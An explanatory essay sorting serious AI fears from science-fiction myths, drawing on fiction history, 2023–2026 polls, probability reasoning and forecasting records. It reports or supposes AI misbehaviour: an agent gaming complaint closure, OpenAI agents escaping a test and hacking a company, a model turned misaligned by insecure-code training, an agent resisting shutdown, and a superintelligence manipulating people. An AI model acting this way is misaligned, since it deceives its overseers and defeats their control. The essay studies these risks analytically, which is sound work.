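# Which fears about AI are serious, and which are science-fiction myths?

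## What do people fear about AI, and where do the images come from?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers both to computer systems that do tasks normally requiring a human mind, such as writing, translating, recognising a face or planning a route, and to the field that builds them. People feared such systems before any existed. Their fears range from lost jobs, fraud and faulty decisions to robot uprisings and human extinction, and some come with a much clearer account than others of how the harm would happen. These fears come from the news, people's own work, and a century and a half of novels and films.

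### The basic concepts

A *model* is a trained AI program, such as the one behind a chatbot. Its makers start with a very large mathematical function full of adjustable numbers, run it on a great many examples, and use an automatic procedure to adjust the numbers until the output is closer to what they want. A chatbot is trained mostly on text, and the basic exercise is to predict what comes next. Further training then favours the kinds of answer the makers prefer. Because the makers do not write out the model's behaviour rule by rule, they can test what it does but cannot work out its behaviour by reading the code, as they could with an ordinary program. Many worries about AI start from this limitation.

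An *agent* is a model that has tools and carries out many steps towards a goal on its own. A chatbot asked for a cheap flight replies with text, but an agent with a web browser and a card number can search for flights, compare them, fill in the form and pay. After each step, the software feeds the result back into the model, which produces the next action. The user may look only at the outcome.

*Superintelligence* means a hypothetical AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. *Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intended. A system pursues a goal if it keeps taking steps that lead there, whether or not it has wishes or feelings. For example, an agent trained to close customer complaints quickly might learn to mark them as resolved without resolving them, because its training favoured this even though nobody asked for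 it.

AI can cause harm through misuse, error or loss of control. Misuse means that a person does harm on purpose and the AI works as that person wants, as when a thief uses a model to imitate a bank customer's voice and empties the account. An error occurs when the system fails at its task and nobody intended the result, as when the bank's fraud detector mistakes an honest customer for a thief and freezes a month's wages. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. This would happen if an agent running the bank's computers kept operating after the staff had tried to shut it down. A misaligned agent does not always lead to loss of control. An agent that closes complaints too fast is misaligned, but the company can still switch it off.

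### The stock images

The English writer Samuel Butler raised the idea of machines replacing people in an 1863 article and returned to it in his 1872 novel, *Erewhon*. Three of the novel's chapters reproduce an imaginary treatise, the "Book of the Machines", which argues that machines have evolved so far in a thousand years that nobody can say where they will stop, and that it is therefore safer to halt them now. The people of Erewhon accordingly ban machinery. Butler's machines do not hate anyone, and there is no battle. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing, one of the founders of computing, referred to the novel when he predicted that machines would at some stage take control.

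The image of a robot revolt came from *R.U.R.*, a 1920 Czech play by Karel Čapek that also introduced the word "robot", from a Slavonic word for forced labour. Čapek's robots are artificial servants who grow more capable, rise against their masters and kill most of humanity. In doing so they lose the secret of how to make more of themselves. The story is as much about workers and owners as about technology, and later stories of robot uprisings have kept its outline, in which people build a class of servants, treat them as property, and suffer when they revolt.

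Isaac Asimov, who began publishing his robot stories around 1940, was tired of plots in which robots turn on their makers. He called this the "Frankenstein complex", after Mary Shelley's 1818 novel about a man-made creature. His own robots have three built-in laws, in order of priority: they may not harm people, they must obey them, and they must protect themselves. Asimov thus treated the danger as a design problem, and in many of his plots well-meant rules produce strange results. Jack Williamson took the idea further in *With Folded Hands* (1947), where robots ordered to guard people from harm do it so thoroughly that people are no longer allowed to do anything.

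HAL 9000, the shipboard computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), represents the calm machine that kills. It has cameras, a soft voice and control of the ship, but no real body. HAL sees the crew's readiness to disconnect it as a danger to the mission, and kills all but one of them before the survivor shuts it down.

*The Terminator* (1984) added a war between humans and machines. A military computer network, Skynet, turns on humanity, sets off a nuclear attack and sends armed robots after the survivors. News editors have often used stills from the series to illustrate modest technical advances, so many people picture its metal skeleton when they think of AI risk. In *The Matrix* (1999), the machines have already won the war and hold people captive in a simulation that nearly all of them take for real life. Public arguments about AI also include a milder form of captivity,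 in which machines keep people as pets.

Fiction has friendly machines too, such as R2-D2 in *Star Wars* and the rubbish-collecting robot in *WALL-E*. In most of the frightening images, the machine itself is the enemy, it has a face or at least a voice, and the harm is sudden and visible. Less dramatic harms, such as a forged voice on the telephone or a wrongly refused loan, are harder to make into a good film.

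### What people say they fear

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes a truck driver from Minnesota who brought up *The Terminator* and said that people relate to it. His own main worry was his job, as he could picture self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. Both concerns also appear in the poll behind the report. The AP-NORC Center surveyed 2,140 US adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, and about eight in ten called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. About as many wanted it to protect the country's workers. On the pace of development, 64% thought it too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow.

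Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, published the largest survey comparing many fears about AI. The polling firm YouGov carried it out online in November and December 2025 among 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over. According to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking*, 64% worried about job losses, 56% about losing the ability to think for themselves and 52% about misinformation. The fewest, 27%, worried about a rogue AI destroying civilisation. Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in the subject, but the order of the answers is hardly flattering to its product, and only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make the right decisions about the technology. The survey also predates the public warnings and incidents of 2026, so the 27% figure may be out of date.

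About one in five people who named losing their own judgment as a fear said they would struggle if AI disappeared tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who did not name it. So the people most dependent on AI are often not the ones who worry about dependence.

Many people in more recent polls also feared human misuse of technology and the loss of jobs and privacy. ABC News, *The Washington Post* and the firm Ipsos polled 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October 2026. According to WOAI's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026), 73% saw a high risk that AI would lead to the hacking of secure systems and 65% feared major job losses. When YouGov asked about technology in general, in about March 2026, 84% were concerned about its effect on misinformation, 83% about privacy, 79% about children's development and 76% about government surveillance. Clearer Thinking, an organisation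 that runs psychological studies, compared 16 concerns about AI using data from October 2025. The possible suffering of AI systems, which many novelists have taken seriously, came clearly last.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, asked US adults whether they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. People were the greater concern for 52% and AI agents for 33%, while 12% gave no opinion. The question did not cover harm caused by error, and because respondents could pick only one answer, the results don't show how many hold both fears. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

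### How the question shapes the answer

Quinnipiac also found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, a figure that made the headline. It combines 38% who were very concerned with 35% who were somewhat concerned, and the question was about what future systems "could potentially" do. Someone who thinks the danger is remote but not absurd can honestly answer "somewhat", so the figure measures how many people take the possibility seriously enough to be uneasy, not how many expect it to happen.

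In a poll for *Politico*, summarised in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), the firm Public First instead asked respondents to rate the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. It found that 17% thought this was "almost certain", 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. A headline writer can therefore report 37% or 63%, depending on whether they count the moderate answers.

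The number is lower when people are asked what is likely. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of registered voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. Only 6% of the sample put AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. This may mean that the belief is shallow. It may also be that people don't think voting could do anything about it, or that rent and medical bills are more immediate concerns.

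YouGov has the longest run of comparable answers on how concerned people are that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". It asked 20,810 US adults in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and a smaller sample that November (YouGov, 2023), with much the same result. In 2026, a version of the question about technology in general drew a similar share. These polls may therefore partly measure a broad unease about where technology is going.

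| Source | Date and sample (all US) | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder | Nov–Dec 2025, 51,993 people aged 16+ | Worried about a rogue AI destroying civilisation, among other fears | 27% |
| Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% |
| YouGov | About March 2026, adults | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
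| YouGov | November 2023, 1,989 adults | Concerned that AI will end the human race (top two answers) | 43% |
| YouGov | April 2023, 20,810 adults | Same question (top two answers) | 46% |
| The Express Tribune | 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026, adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

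In an older YouGov poll that asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction, 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. More said the same of nuclear weapons (70%) and a world war (67%), and 25% said it of an alien invasion. People evidently give such answers freely, so polls like these are better evidence of how people rank AI against other dangers than of how likely they think it is to cause extinction.

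Even when pollsters ask whether AI is good or bad for society, the answers depend on how they word the question. In the October poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, 57% considered AI bad for society. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026) reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults a month earlier, only 39% said AI was having a negative impact. Another 11% saw a positive impact, and the remaining half were unsure or didn't answer. A month of bad news is unlikely to explain the 18-point gap, since the Reuters figure had risen by only three points in the month before.

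### Who has become more worried

Liberal Americans have become more concerned that AI could cause human extinction, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026. When asked the same question as in 2023, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. In 2023, conservatives were, if anything, slightly more worried than liberals.

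The partisan split over AI risk is fairly new, or at least depends on the measure. Clearer Thinking's October 2025 data showed no statistically significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI, and all its demographic factors together explained only 8% of the differences between people. By September 2026, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Partisans often follow their leaders, and President Donald Trump, a Republican, had by then dismissed warnings of extinction, but the polls do not test whether this explains the split. The parties still agree on a good deal. For example, Ortutay and Sanders report that most Democrats and most Republicans want the government to keep AI under human control.

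Age also matters. In the ABC poll, 65% of adults under 30 saw AI as harmful, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) links young people's growing unease to jobs. Familiarity with AI has no consistent effect on these fears. In Anthropic's survey, 54% of people who used AI daily at work worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who never used it. But in YouGov's older extinction poll, 63% of frequent users were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it.

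Several of the highest figures date from mid to late September 2026, after OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had disclosed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked another company. Heads of AI companies were also calling for slower development, and 69% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the news of those calls. Some of the worry may fade as news coverage declines. Quinnipiac asked a less dramatic question, whether AI will do more harm than good in daily life, and 53% said more harm, little changed from March.

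### Outside the United States

Much of the polling on AI is of Americans, whose views are not typical. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) describes a nine-country survey in which 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said that AI already harms society, against 35% in continental Europe. Much of the difference comes from undecided respondents. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, 41% to 45% gave a neutral answer or did not know. Men were more positive than women in all nine countries, and Dessewffy suggests that women suffer most from deepfakes (forged images or recordings made with AI) and from harassment that AI makes easier.

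These respondents were judging present harm, so their answers are not directly comparable with the American figures on extinction. The data on jobs cover more countries. Lippert and colleagues (2026) surveyed 37 countries for the Pew Research Center. Their report, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, also found that concern about AI was especially widespread in high-income countries.

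## How can a serious fear be told from a myth?

Polls show which dangers people have in mind, but not whether their fears are well founded. A fear is *serious* if someone can state the steps that lead to the harm, AI systems have the necessary abilities or are close to having them, and there is relevant evidence. It is a *myth* if it assumes something the harm does not require, or if nobody can state a workable mechanism. Five questions help to tell them apart.

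### Five tests

One test of a fear is whether anyone can state the steps that lead to harm. In fraud with a forged voice, a thief finds a recording of a young woman online, uses a model to imitate her voice, telephones her parents with a story about an accident, and asks for money. Anyone can check each of these steps. But nobody can check the idea that the internet will one day "wake up" and turn on its users until someone explains what waking up would consist of and how it would hurt anybody.

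*Do systems have the abilities that the steps require?* To defeat human soldiers, an army of robots would need excellent control of its limbs in unfamiliar places. The researcher Ege Erdil, a guest in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, expects that during 2027 AI will be able to control robots well enough to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed, which takes far less skill than fighting a war. But AI can already break into computers, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026.

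*Who or what would bring the harm about, and why?* The Minnesota truck driver who feared for his job could answer that a haulage firm would replace him because a self-driving truck needs neither wages nor sleep. Nobody has to intend harm for that to happen, or for errors or misaligned agents to cause harm. But a story in which a computer starts killing people only because the plot needs a villain gives no cause for the harm.

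One test is whether something like the feared event has already happened on a small scale. If a bank's fraud detector wrongly freezes one customer's account, the same fault could affect thousands. But a small case doesn't prove that a large one will follow, because people may notice the fault and repair it first. Some sceptics expect AI systems in general to fail in minor ways before they fail disastrously, and expect people to learn from the minor failures. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), who reject most of the sceptical arguments they survey in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reply that nobody knows how quickly a system might improve or how it might fail. Nor does the lack of a small case show that a fear is a myth, since nobody had seen a small nuclear explosion before the first large one.

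One test is whether the fear still makes sense without the malice, feelings and metal bodies that are common in science fiction. *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, a list from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, treats all three as misconceptions. HAL 9000 would still control a spaceship and have a goal that the crew might obstruct, even without his soft voice and any feelings he may have. Čapek's robots would have no reason to revolt if they didn't resent their servitude.

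A fear can be a myth as films portray it but serious in a plainer form. AI doesn't need to resent people to be dangerous, which is as true now as it was in 1920, but whether AI has the abilities a fear depends on can change within a year.

### Treating a film as evidence

*The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) argues that people often treat *The Terminator* as a historical case, though few take it for a prophecy. When someone mentions building a very smart AI, for example, a listener objects that this led to nuclear war in the film. Yudkowsky has long warned that advanced AI is dangerous, but he still rejects the film as evidence because its writers chose the war to make a good plot.

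A forecaster can give one outcome 30% and another 20%, or admit to not knowing, but a novelist has to pick one outcome and supply all the details. Every added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. The choice of outcome is also skewed. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who pointed out that films hardly ever show humanity suddenly going extinct. Bostrom thought this would be no fun to watch but might be much more probable than a war in which human heroes beat the robots.

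Yudkowsky explains this in terms of *bits* of evidence, each of which halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Suppose it takes 100 bits to specify the future in *The Matrix*, where humans are held captive in capsules. That future is then one of 2<sup>100</sup> possibilities, a number with 31 digits. If it is among the four that remain after 98 bits of evidence, it is worth considering, and a few more bits would come close to settling the question. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to find which possibilities are worth considering, and a person who starts by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true has skipped that step.

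Films also influence which questions people ask. Someone who pictures two armies will ask who would win, and may never ask what kinds of AI people could build or how much depends on the way they build them. Reasoning from films can reassure people as well as frighten them, but watching heroes defeat machines teaches a viewer nothing about whether real people could. Yudkowsky's alternative is a superintelligence that wins almost at once with microscopic technology. Nobody has observed that either, and it has to pass the same tests.

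Fiction can still raise questions worth asking. In *Erewhon*, Butler asked whether people should halt their machines before it is too late, but the answer has to come from outside the novel.

### Dismissing an idea because it sounds like a film

People also make the opposite mistake and reject an idea because they know it from fiction. The release of energy from atoms was such an idea in the early 1930s. People knew it mainly from H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, according to Scientific American's *Leo Szilard, a traffic light and a slice of nuclear history*. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Today in Science History quotes the remark from the next day's *Times*. In New Zealand, the Otago Daily Times reported it in *Splitting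 of the Atom* (1933), under the words "A theory exploded".

The physicist Leo Szilard read the report in London. According to Hargittai (2023), he was still thinking about the report while waiting at a traffic light near Russell Square when he saw how it might be done. If a neutron (one of the particles in an atom's core) could split an atom and the split released two more neutrons, those two could split two more atoms, then four, then eight. This is a nuclear chain reaction. The United States tested the first atomic bomb less than twelve years later. The Future of Life Institute says the idea came less than 24 hours after the speech. That timing may be inaccurate, because Szilard told the story in two versions, and the BBC's *A Point of View* notes that the date could be September or October.

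Rutherford was less foolish than the anecdote makes him look. He was discussing the use of an accelerator to fire protons at atoms, and he was right that this method uses far more energy than it releases. People took his verdict on that one method as a verdict on atomic energy in general. His reasons also came from laboratory work and had nothing to do with Wells. The case is still a good warning, because anyone who had dismissed atomic energy on the grounds that it came from a novel would have been wrong about the physics.

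An idea's resemblance to fiction is not evidence for or against it. Many ideas from fiction come to nothing, like the flying cars mentioned in the Future of Life Institute's list. But the list also mentions the Astronomer Royal who wrongly called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956.

### How the probabilities combine

Once someone has stated the steps, the next thing to ask is how likely the whole chain is. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose an agent runs a bank's computers, and it can do lasting damage only if five things happen:

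1. It pursues something the bank did not intend.
2. The bank's tests miss this.
3. It gains access to the payment system.
4. It keeps running when the staff try to stop it.
5. Nobody repairs the damage in time.

If each of the five steps has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If each has a 50% chance, the result is about 3%. People who disagree moderately about each step can therefore differ tenfold about the overall chance.

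| Chance of each step | All of 5 steps happen | All of 10 steps happen |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |

Sceptics have argued that AI could end humanity only if a long series of conditions all hold, so the catastrophe fails if any one of them fails. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, who cite this argument, answer that AI is already harmful and that even a benign system can be a disaster in the wrong hands. The sceptics are right to multiply the probabilities along a chain, but misuse is a second chain, and each additional chain raises the total probability of harm. If three independent routes each have a 33% chance of leading to the same harm, the chance that all three fail is 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67, or about 30%, which leaves about a 70% chance of harm. Ten independent routes at 3% each give a 26% chance.

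But routes are rarely fully independent. If they all require superintelligence, and superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving, the total cannot exceed 50% no matter how many routes there are. Steps also depend on one another. An agent that has already got past the bank's tests may well be harder to stop than an average one, so estimating each step in isolation will probably make the total too low.

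The method is also easy to abuse. A sceptic can lower the answer by splitting one step into three and doubting each, and a worrier can raise it by thinking of more routes. It is more useful for locating a disagreement, because two people who get 33% and 3% can go through the steps and see which ones they disagree on.

The seriousness of a fear depends on the size of the possible loss as well as its probability. A 90% chance of a harm that kills 10,000 people means an expected loss of 9,000 lives. A 1% chance of one that kills 10 million means an expected loss of 100,000. The unlikely harm is worse by this measure, and people insure houses that will probably never burn down for the same reason. What to do about a harm also depends on how much the risk can be reduced. Halving the probability of the likely harm would save 4,500 lives on average. Cutting that of the unlikely one from 1% to 0.9%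 would save 10,000, but only if someone knows how to do it.

### How small a chance can people ignore?

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) turns this reasoning into a rule: the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Huw Price, a philosopher, formerly directed a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. He was responding to a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks.

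His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers, they estimated the risk at about 1 in 100 launches.

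Price suggests the accident rate of commercial airliners as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could threaten the human species. He assumes about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, which is roughly one accident in 10 million flights. By this standard, a modest case is enough to justify investigating a danger, but someone who wants to dismiss it needs to be almost certain. Hospitals already treat suspected heart attacks this way, accepting many false alarms to avoid missing a real one.

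Critics object that tiny, guessed probabilities can justify anything. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*. In their example, an unarmed stranger demands a man's wallet and threatens to kill a quadrillion people by magic if the man refuses. The man thinks the threat has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being real, but the expected loss is still a thousand lives. If he lowers his estimate, the stranger can name a bigger number. By the same logic, Price's rule might forbid almost any new technology.

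Price concedes that this objection is reasonable, and says that in practice people have to rely on experts to decide which warnings to heed. He adds that it hardly applies to AI, because the probabilities that worried researchers give are far from tiny. Their estimates are indeed that high, but they are disputed. The airline figure is also much firmer than any available for AI, since it rests on millions of real flights. No developer could show that a new system met a standard of 1 in 10 million, so governments that applied the limit literally would have to ban any system that a few serious experts distrusted.

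False alarms can also do harm. In *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), a panel of 17 experts assembled for Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence warned that fear and suspicion could slow AI down or drive it underground, and so delay work on making it safe.

Price's rule is more convincing as a guide to what to investigate than to what to ban. The mugger's threat fails at once when someone asks for the steps and the abilities behind it. A fear that passes those tests deserves attention even at low odds. The physicist Enrico Fermi once called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility." When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said 10%. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that opposes building superintelligence, reports that Rabi replied that 10% is not remote. The two men disagreed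 only about whether 10% was small enough to disregard.

### How earlier verdicts have aged

Some of the best-known dismissals of AI risk rested on what systems could do at the time. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, told a reporter that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. In the interview, published in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said that both might be real problems in hundreds of years, but that nobody could work on them productively yet. He also said that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He worried more about job losses, and said so again at a conference the next year, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. The Future of Life Institute defends Ng, saying that he did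 care about safety but expected advanced AI later than others did.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote a reply to the Mars comparison: nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but companies and universities are already putting huge resources into making AI more capable. A closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity there without considering what people would breathe.

The Stanford panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". That was a fair judgement in 2016, but the reasons behind it have not held up well. The panel described AI systems as specialised tools that each took years of careful construction, and thought superhuman robots were probably impossible. Looking back on the project in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*, Grosz and Stone (2018) wrote that general-purpose AI "remains science fiction". By 2026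 a single model could write software, hold a conversation and prove theorems. The panel was also too optimistic about self-driving cars, which it expected to be commonplace soon. Ten years later, most cars still had a human driver.

The Future of Life Institute's list of AI myths, which dates from the 2010s, was accurate when written but is now out of date. The list includes the belief that people who worry about AI think superhuman AI is only a few years away, because most of them then guessed it was at least decades off. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

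Forecasters have recently underestimated AI more often than they have overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous problems with a million-dollar prize for each. AI solved one of them in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

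Some forecasters were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was a score of 40% by the end of 2025. The actual score was 40.7%. The same forecasters underestimated the score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 percentage points.

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Within a few months, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he had come to expect it by 2030. He argues that AI research consists largely of well-defined problems with checkable results, the kind on which AI has advanced fastest in mathematics, and that AI which improves AI will speed up everything else. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is very little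 evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel answers that they solved a Millennium problem without that ability. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) addresses a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing of the kind. Patel agrees that models still lack basic learning abilities, which limits their usefulness in ordinary jobs.

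Opinions still differ widely. In the debate that Patel hosted in late November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would outdo every human expert before 2029 through a rapid burst of self-improvement, and his median date for full automation was 2040. His opponent, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, put the chance above 50%. Patel's view changed so much in three months that it could also change back, and the field has a long history of overoptimism. In 1956 its founders expected ten men to make significant progress in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language.

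Todd's scores also mostly concern what AI can do and how much money it earns. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

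## Could robots become conscious, turn evil and rise up?

In the usual film plot, robots develop feelings, come to hate people and attack them. The Future of Life Institute finds three misconceptions in this plot: that AI has to be conscious to be dangerous, that it has to be evil, and that it has to have a robot body. Its example is a headline in which Stephen Hawking warns that the rise of robots may be disastrous. Articles like this usually carry a picture of an armed robot, and the institute thinks they describe exactly the scenario that AI researchers do not worry about. The institute is a campaign group with an interest in arguing that AI is dangerous even without robots, so its arguments need testing.

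### Does it matter whether a machine is conscious?

A being is conscious if it has experiences, such as seeing colours or feeling pain. The institute argues that people need to know what a superintelligence would do, whether or not it is conscious. It gives the example of being hit by a driverless car. The injury depends on the car's weight and speed, and would be the same whether or not the car felt anything.

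This works for a car, because engineers can explain everything a car does without mentioning feelings. It works less well if consciousness changes behaviour. Pain makes an animal avoid whatever hurt it, so a machine that suffered might try hard to stop whatever was causing the suffering, even if that was its owners. Philosophers disagree about whether the feeling itself causes any of this behaviour or whether the underlying processes cause all of it. Consciousness might add a way for machines to become harmful, but a machine without feelings could also resist its owners, for example because it cannot finish a task once they have switched it off.

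Some people draw comfort from the idea that only a conscious machine could match human abilities. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked about this idea in a survey of 825 US adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. Among the AI researchers, no majority held this view about any of the abilities in the survey.

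Respondents to the same May 2024 survey estimated how likely it was that an AI system with subjective experience already existed or would exist by a given date. The table shows their median answers.

| An AI system with subjective experience | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Exists now (2024) | 1% | 5% |
| Will exist by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Will exist by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Will never exist | 10% | 25% |

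The averages for 2024 were much higher than the medians, at 12% for the researchers and 16% for the public, so a minority in each group must have thought it quite likely that some AI was already conscious. The answers also depend on how the question is asked. When asked for the year in which the chance of conscious AI would reach 50%, both groups gave a median of 2050, but this version did not allow the answer "never". AI researchers know how the systems work, but most are not specialists in consciousness, and specialists have no agreed test for it either. The median estimate in both groups was a 60% chance that people would be able to tell if an AI became conscious. The survey also predates the systems of 2025 and 2026.

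A chatbot's statements about its feelings are poor evidence of whether it has any. It has learned from text by people, who often describe their feelings, and its makers can train it to say that it has feelings or that it doesn't. According to Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, fluent, responsive language gives readers the impression of a mind behind it, even when they know they are dealing with a computer. They call this "linguistic pareidolia" and compare it to seeing faces in clouds. Even in the 1960s, users credited ELIZA, a simple program that turned their own remarks into questions, with understanding and sympathy. Psychologists have also found that people describe an animation of moving triangles and circles as a story of pursuit and escape.

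Freire and colleagues point to one theory of why people do this. Mistaking a bush in the wind for a predator does little harm, while missing a real predator can be fatal, so evolution may have favoured people who see agents everywhere. The researchers also distinguish competence from conscious experience, which films tend to merge. A system can plan and act well without experiencing anything, so its competence is not evidence that it has feelings.

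The best objection to the institute's argument is that if a conscious AI system can suffer, its owners can wrong it even if it never harms anyone. The example of the car does not address that problem. Consciousness could also affect safety indirectly, because people who believe that a system is suffering may hesitate to switch it off, whether or not they are right. In 2022 a Google engineer claimed that one of the company's language models had developed subjective experience, and many commentators dismissed the idea as premature.

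Clearer Thinking's poll found that few people rank AI suffering high among their worries. But in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the typical researcher and the typical member of the public would both give an AI at least some moral consideration once they were about two-thirds confident that it had experiences. Strong majorities wanted such systems to be accountable for their actions, but few supported giving them votes or citizenship. Among the public, 41% said that developers should never choose to build them, compared with 17% of the researchers.

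People's answers match the film plot, and may be influenced by it. Of the public, 59% thought that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and 14% disagreed. Among the researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. Neither group reached a consensus on whether such systems would treat humanity better or worse.

### Does a dangerous machine have to be evil?

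The institute considers the fear of evil machines misplaced, because it sees the danger in the machines' competence. People who build a hydroelectric dam do not generally hate ants, but they will drown the ants if there is an anthill on the site. A superintelligence might likewise harm people without hating them if they were in the way of its goals.

The anthill comparison shows that harm does not require hatred, but not that AI will ever relate to people as people relate to ants. People design AI systems, choose their aims and test them before release, whereas the ants had no such control over the builders. The serious dispute is about whether people do this well enough. The comparison also depends on an enormous gap in ability between AI and people, which nobody has observed.

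A model can also behave like a villain without hating anyone. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that after they trained a model on computer code with hidden security flaws, it answered unrelated questions by saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. Models learn from human writing that includes plenty of villains, and the wrong training can push them towards imitating one. If such a model controlled something important, it could do harm whether or not it meant what it wrote. As the institute argues, AI can cause harm without being evil, but developers still have good reason to look out for behaviour that seems evil.

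The institute argues that machines can have goals in a narrow sense and can be dangerous because of them, in reply to some sceptics who say that machines cannot turn against anyone because they cannot want anything. Its example is a heat-seeking missile, which keeps correcting its course towards a target and so threatens anyone it is chasing.

But a missile only pursues the kind of target its makers chose. For an uprising, machines would need a goal that people did not intend and that conflicted with human interests in general, and they would have to keep pursuing it while people tried to stop them. Machines would not need feelings to do this, since staying switched on helps with almost any goal, but the missile example does not show that an uprising will happen.

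### Does it need a body?

A misaligned superintelligence would need only an internet connection to do harm, according to the institute. It could make money on the financial markets, manipulate leaders, design new weapons, and pay or trick people into doing physical work without knowing what it was for. People control tigers through intelligence rather than strength, and the institute infers that humanity might lose control if it stopped being the most intelligent species.

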